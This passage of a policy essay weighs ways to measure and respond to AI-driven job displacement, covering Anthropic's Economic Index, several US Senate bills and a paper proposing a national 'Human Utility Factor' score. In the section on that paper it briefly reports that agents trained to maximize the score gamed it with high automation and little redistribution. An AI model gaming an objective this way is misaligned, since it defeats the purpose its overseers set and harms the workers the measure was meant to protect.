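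The letter's only request is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders act now to understand the economics of very powerful AI and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" toward complementing people. It gives neither governments nor companies a task of their own, and it doesn't mention a tax, a reporting duty or a test.

More than 200 people initially signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total soon approached 2,000. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the statement being "tight and vague", but that vagueness also makes the agreement weak evidence for any particular arrangement. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered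 the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied in effect that developers are already steering AI, because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

Cochrane's objection is a good one against unspecified guardrails, but it is much weaker against the request to understand the economics, since a lack of understanding is a reason to collect data.

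### Leaving it to labor policy

Several proposals in Congress address economic disruption without involving model testers. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed providing 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, twice the usual length, when unemployment rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The Make AI Work for Americans Act would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers among the act's supporters. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who signed the July letter, also supports it.

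These bills do what the distribution objection recommends. But a benefit that starts when unemployment jumps would not address the clearest warning sign so far, the drop in hiring of young people into exposed occupations. A graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, however long it lasts, because eligibility depends on past earnings. Kelly's fund could pay to train that graduate, but someone would have to choose an occupation, and the training would be wasted if next year's models could do the work. Even the lightest arrangement therefore needs information that labor policy alone doesn't produce.

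### Anthropic's Economic Index

Some of that information is in developers' own records. Since 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index based on how people use its model, Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, including what skills were involved, how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use. Anthropic also matches tasks to the occupations that usually involve them, which lets it compare usage with wages.

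In the latest edition, released in June, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each relied on a single week. It sorts Claude's output into more than 30 types, such as reports, emails and apps. It also links usage to survey responses from about 9,700 people, after excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions, and samples up to 20 sessions per person.

People delegate more of their work to Claude in some products than in others. When they produce a blog post or article in Anthropic's ordinary chat or its Cowork product, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which people use for longer delegated tasks, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Model quality explains only part of this kind of difference, because people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code even among conversations that used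 the same model, Sonnet. A displacement test of the bare model would therefore miss the effect of the product around it.

In the survey, over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs in that time, and 38% of those people (about 4% of the sample) gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried much more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

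That optimism deserves some caution, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents but are 4% of US employment, and women were only 12% of the sample. The survey also reaches only regular Claude users, so it could miss people who lost work to Claude, such as a bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with it.

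A deeper limitation of the usage data is that transcripts don't show whether an employer is clearing a backlog or replacing its clerks. Anthropic has tried to get around this by asking employers. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people described few layoffs but reduced hiring (*Working with AI*, 2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring was for junior technical positions (*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). By August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

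A company trying to hide displacement would probably not publish those results, so the Index is more than advertising. But Anthropic chooses the questions, the classifier and the publication date. As of mid-November, it had not updated the Index's data page since June 26, although it had released new models in that time.

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would pool several developers' data at the Labor Department. Participation would be voluntary, and no federal agency could treat a company unfavorably for declining. The data would have to be at least 91 days old and could not identify employers, and the published version could not identify developers. These protections would make companies more willing to share data, but would also prevent researchers from linking a firm's AI use to its hiring. The Senate has referred the bill to its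 Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee.

### Two bills on government data

Employers know what happened to the jobs, and two other bills would collect that information from them. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), by Senators Mark R. Warner and Josh Hawley, would require public companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs "substantially due" to AI, people hired because of it, vacancies left unfilled and workers being retrained. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter and write rules extending the requirement to larger private companies. Hawley justified the bill with forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% in five years (Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

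Counting unfilled vacancies is an improvement on counting layoffs, but it only covers positions that somebody occupied in the previous quarter. A company that would have grown from 1,000 employees to 1,100, but uses AI to stay at 1,000, has dismissed nobody and left no existing position empty. It therefore reports zero, even though it created 100 fewer jobs. The bill also lets each company judge what is "substantially due" to AI and contains no penalty for failing to report.

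The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is more of a research program. It would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, track how workers move between affected occupations, and produce employment forecasts with stated margins of uncertainty. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the department would also develop benchmarks to measure which tasks AI can automate, and that employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

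The bill authorizes $6 million over five years to hire up to 20 AI experts at a time, but that would cover only six at $200,000 per person per year.

Neither bill is close to becoming law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the Clarity Act as still in committee. A House draft dated April 30 has matching reporting duties (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the PREPARE Act was referred to committee in December 2025 and has not been amended since. A Senate subcommittee discussed the PREPARE Act at a hearing in July 2026. There, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center suggested linking business surveys to data on actual hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. She also wanted employers' wage records to include occupations.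 Her two suggestions would probably be more useful than another count of layoffs, since they don't depend on an employer's opinion about why it cut a job.

### Research and notice

OpenAI has research categories for other risks, but no developer appears to have one for jobs. The nearest company equivalent is the model in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, though its results don't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI can automate, assist with or leave alone. Readers enter their own predictions about AI's capabilities and adoption, and the model shows the US economy that would result in 2030. In scenarios where growth reaches about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the fastest scenarios, society is far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer.

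Such models lack a reliable link between a capability score and a number of jobs. The PREPARE Act would require the Labor Department to hold a workshop on measurement with economists, labor organizations, and a representative of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Safety testers could then explain what their results mean without having to forecast wages themselves.

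No developer is known to have notified a government of a release on economic grounds. The closest thing in American law is the requirement that most employers with 100 or more workers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The PREPARE Act would add a statement about AI to those notices, but employers give them after they have already decided on the layoff.

A developer could give notice much earlier. It might tell the labor ministry that an upcoming model processes 90% of invoices without correction for 30 cents each, compared with about $4 for a clerk. The developer wouldn't have to predict how many clerks would lose their jobs, because the ministry could use its own employment figures to find where clerks are concentrated. But the notice would have to come many months ahead to be much use to anyone retraining, and developers often don't know that early what a model will be able to do. They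 would also want the ministry to keep the notice from their rivals.

### When every model passes

None of these opponents has fully answered the argument in *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) that every AI system could pass its own assessment while together they raised inequality, reduced household purchasing power and shrank the tax revenue that pays for benefits. Kandasamy compared 32 laws, standards and company frameworks and found none that sets an enforceable numerical limit on such effects. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats AI used in hiring decisions as high-risk, but a firm can comply with every fairness rule and still eliminate thousands of jobs.

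Suppose a release test stops any model expected to displace more than 500,000 workers, and ten developers each release a model that displaces 200,000. All ten pass, and 2 million people lose their jobs. Lowering the limit to 100,000 would stop all ten, including any that society would have wanted.

Kandasamy's remedy is a score for a whole country, the Human Utility Factor, or HUF:

HUF = A × W × E

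A stands for agency, which depends on how many people have work, whether it pays enough to live on and what happens to the hours that automation frees. W is wellbeing, which rises with time for family and rest. E is economic stability, meaning output per person adjusted for inequality and employment. Because the three are multiplied together, a country can't make up for a zero in one with a high score in another. Kandasamy also derives a minimum share of the freed hours that workers must get back, below which any automation does harm, and proposes that regulators enforce it.

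The score isn't ready for that. Kandasamy leaves wellbeing (W) out of the formula for the minimum share because W equals 1 when nothing is automated. But W changes as automation begins, and whether a little automation helps or harms depends on how fast it changes. With the paper's listed parameters and its US figure for inequality, the published formula gives a minimum of about 24%. Including wellbeing lowers that to about 20%, if workers split the freed hours evenly between family and rest. The simulation, which uses learned values for some parameters, gives 42%. The paper's US setting of 10% is below all three minimums, but a country at 30% would meet the first two and fall short of the third.

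The rankings are also unstable. In one comparison, the Nordic settings have the highest peak score, at 1.995, and the American settings the lowest, at 0.895. In a later one, the Nordic settings come last, at 1.859, just below the American settings at 1.899. Kandasamy also reports that software agents trained to maximize the score did so with high automation and little redistribution, the outcome the score was supposed to prevent.

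The formula's weaknesses don't undermine the worry, because the ten-model example is enough to support it. But the worry is at least as strong an objection to a release threshold as to the lighter arrangements. A test of one model can't detect a harm that arises only from many models combined, and Kandasamy's own inputs are national statistics on inequality, employment and public spending. Somebody has to add up the effects of all the models in use. A labor ministry with data from developers and employers could do that much better than an evaluator with one unreleased model, but no ministry currently has both kinds of data.

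### Which objections apply to which arrangement

| Arrangement | Displacement is for legislatures to settle | The product gets worse | Catastrophe testing suffers | Political capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor policy alone | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Ordinary lobbying over taxes and benefits |
| Published usage data | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Barely, if economists do the work | Some: the company chooses what to publish |
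| Research category | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Slightly, if it shares staff with safety tests | Some: whoever pays may bury a finding |
| Notice before release | Barely | Slightly, if it delays a launch | Some, if notices sound like safety warnings | Some, if officials can prolong the process |
| Release threshold | Strongly, unless a legislature sets it | Strongly: customers wait or buy elsewhere | Strongly: useful models keep crossing it | Strongly: a delay is worth lobbying for |

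The objections count almost entirely against the bottom row. The closest real example is S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would bar a developer from releasing a model until the developer had cooperated with federal testers. Congress would have authorized that regime by passing the bill, and this largely answers the objection about legislatures but none of the others.

The pattern arises because a hold makes it expensive to act on an uncertain measurement. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models would seriously disrupt the labor market, and a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. That would be an impressive test by current standards, yet 18 of its 26 alarms, or 69%, would be false. If each alarm meant a three-month hold, developers would lose a combined 54 months of sales on harmless models, and their customers would be unable to use those models during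 the holds. A labor ministry that instead covered each alarm in a paragraph of a report could correct its mistakes in the next edition.

The distribution objection even supports measurement. If legislatures should decide how much displacement to accept and whom to compensate, they need to know what is happening, and developers hold part of the evidence. Someone who relies on that objection has little reason to oppose the Clarity Act or the PREPARE Act, except perhaps their cost.

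Capture is the only objection that also applies to the lighter arrangements lower in the table. A developer can stop publishing an index when the results become embarrassing, and a government can cut a research hub's budget. Compulsory reporting, with published methods and several data sources, would make it harder to do either unnoticed.

But nobody has to act on a published number. Legislators could change that by tying benefits to the data in advance. Under Wyden's proposal, longer benefits would start when unemployment jumps. A similar rule could release training money when hiring in an occupation falls sharply and developers' data shows AI taking over its tasks. This would help people sooner and wouldn't require anyone to hold back a model.
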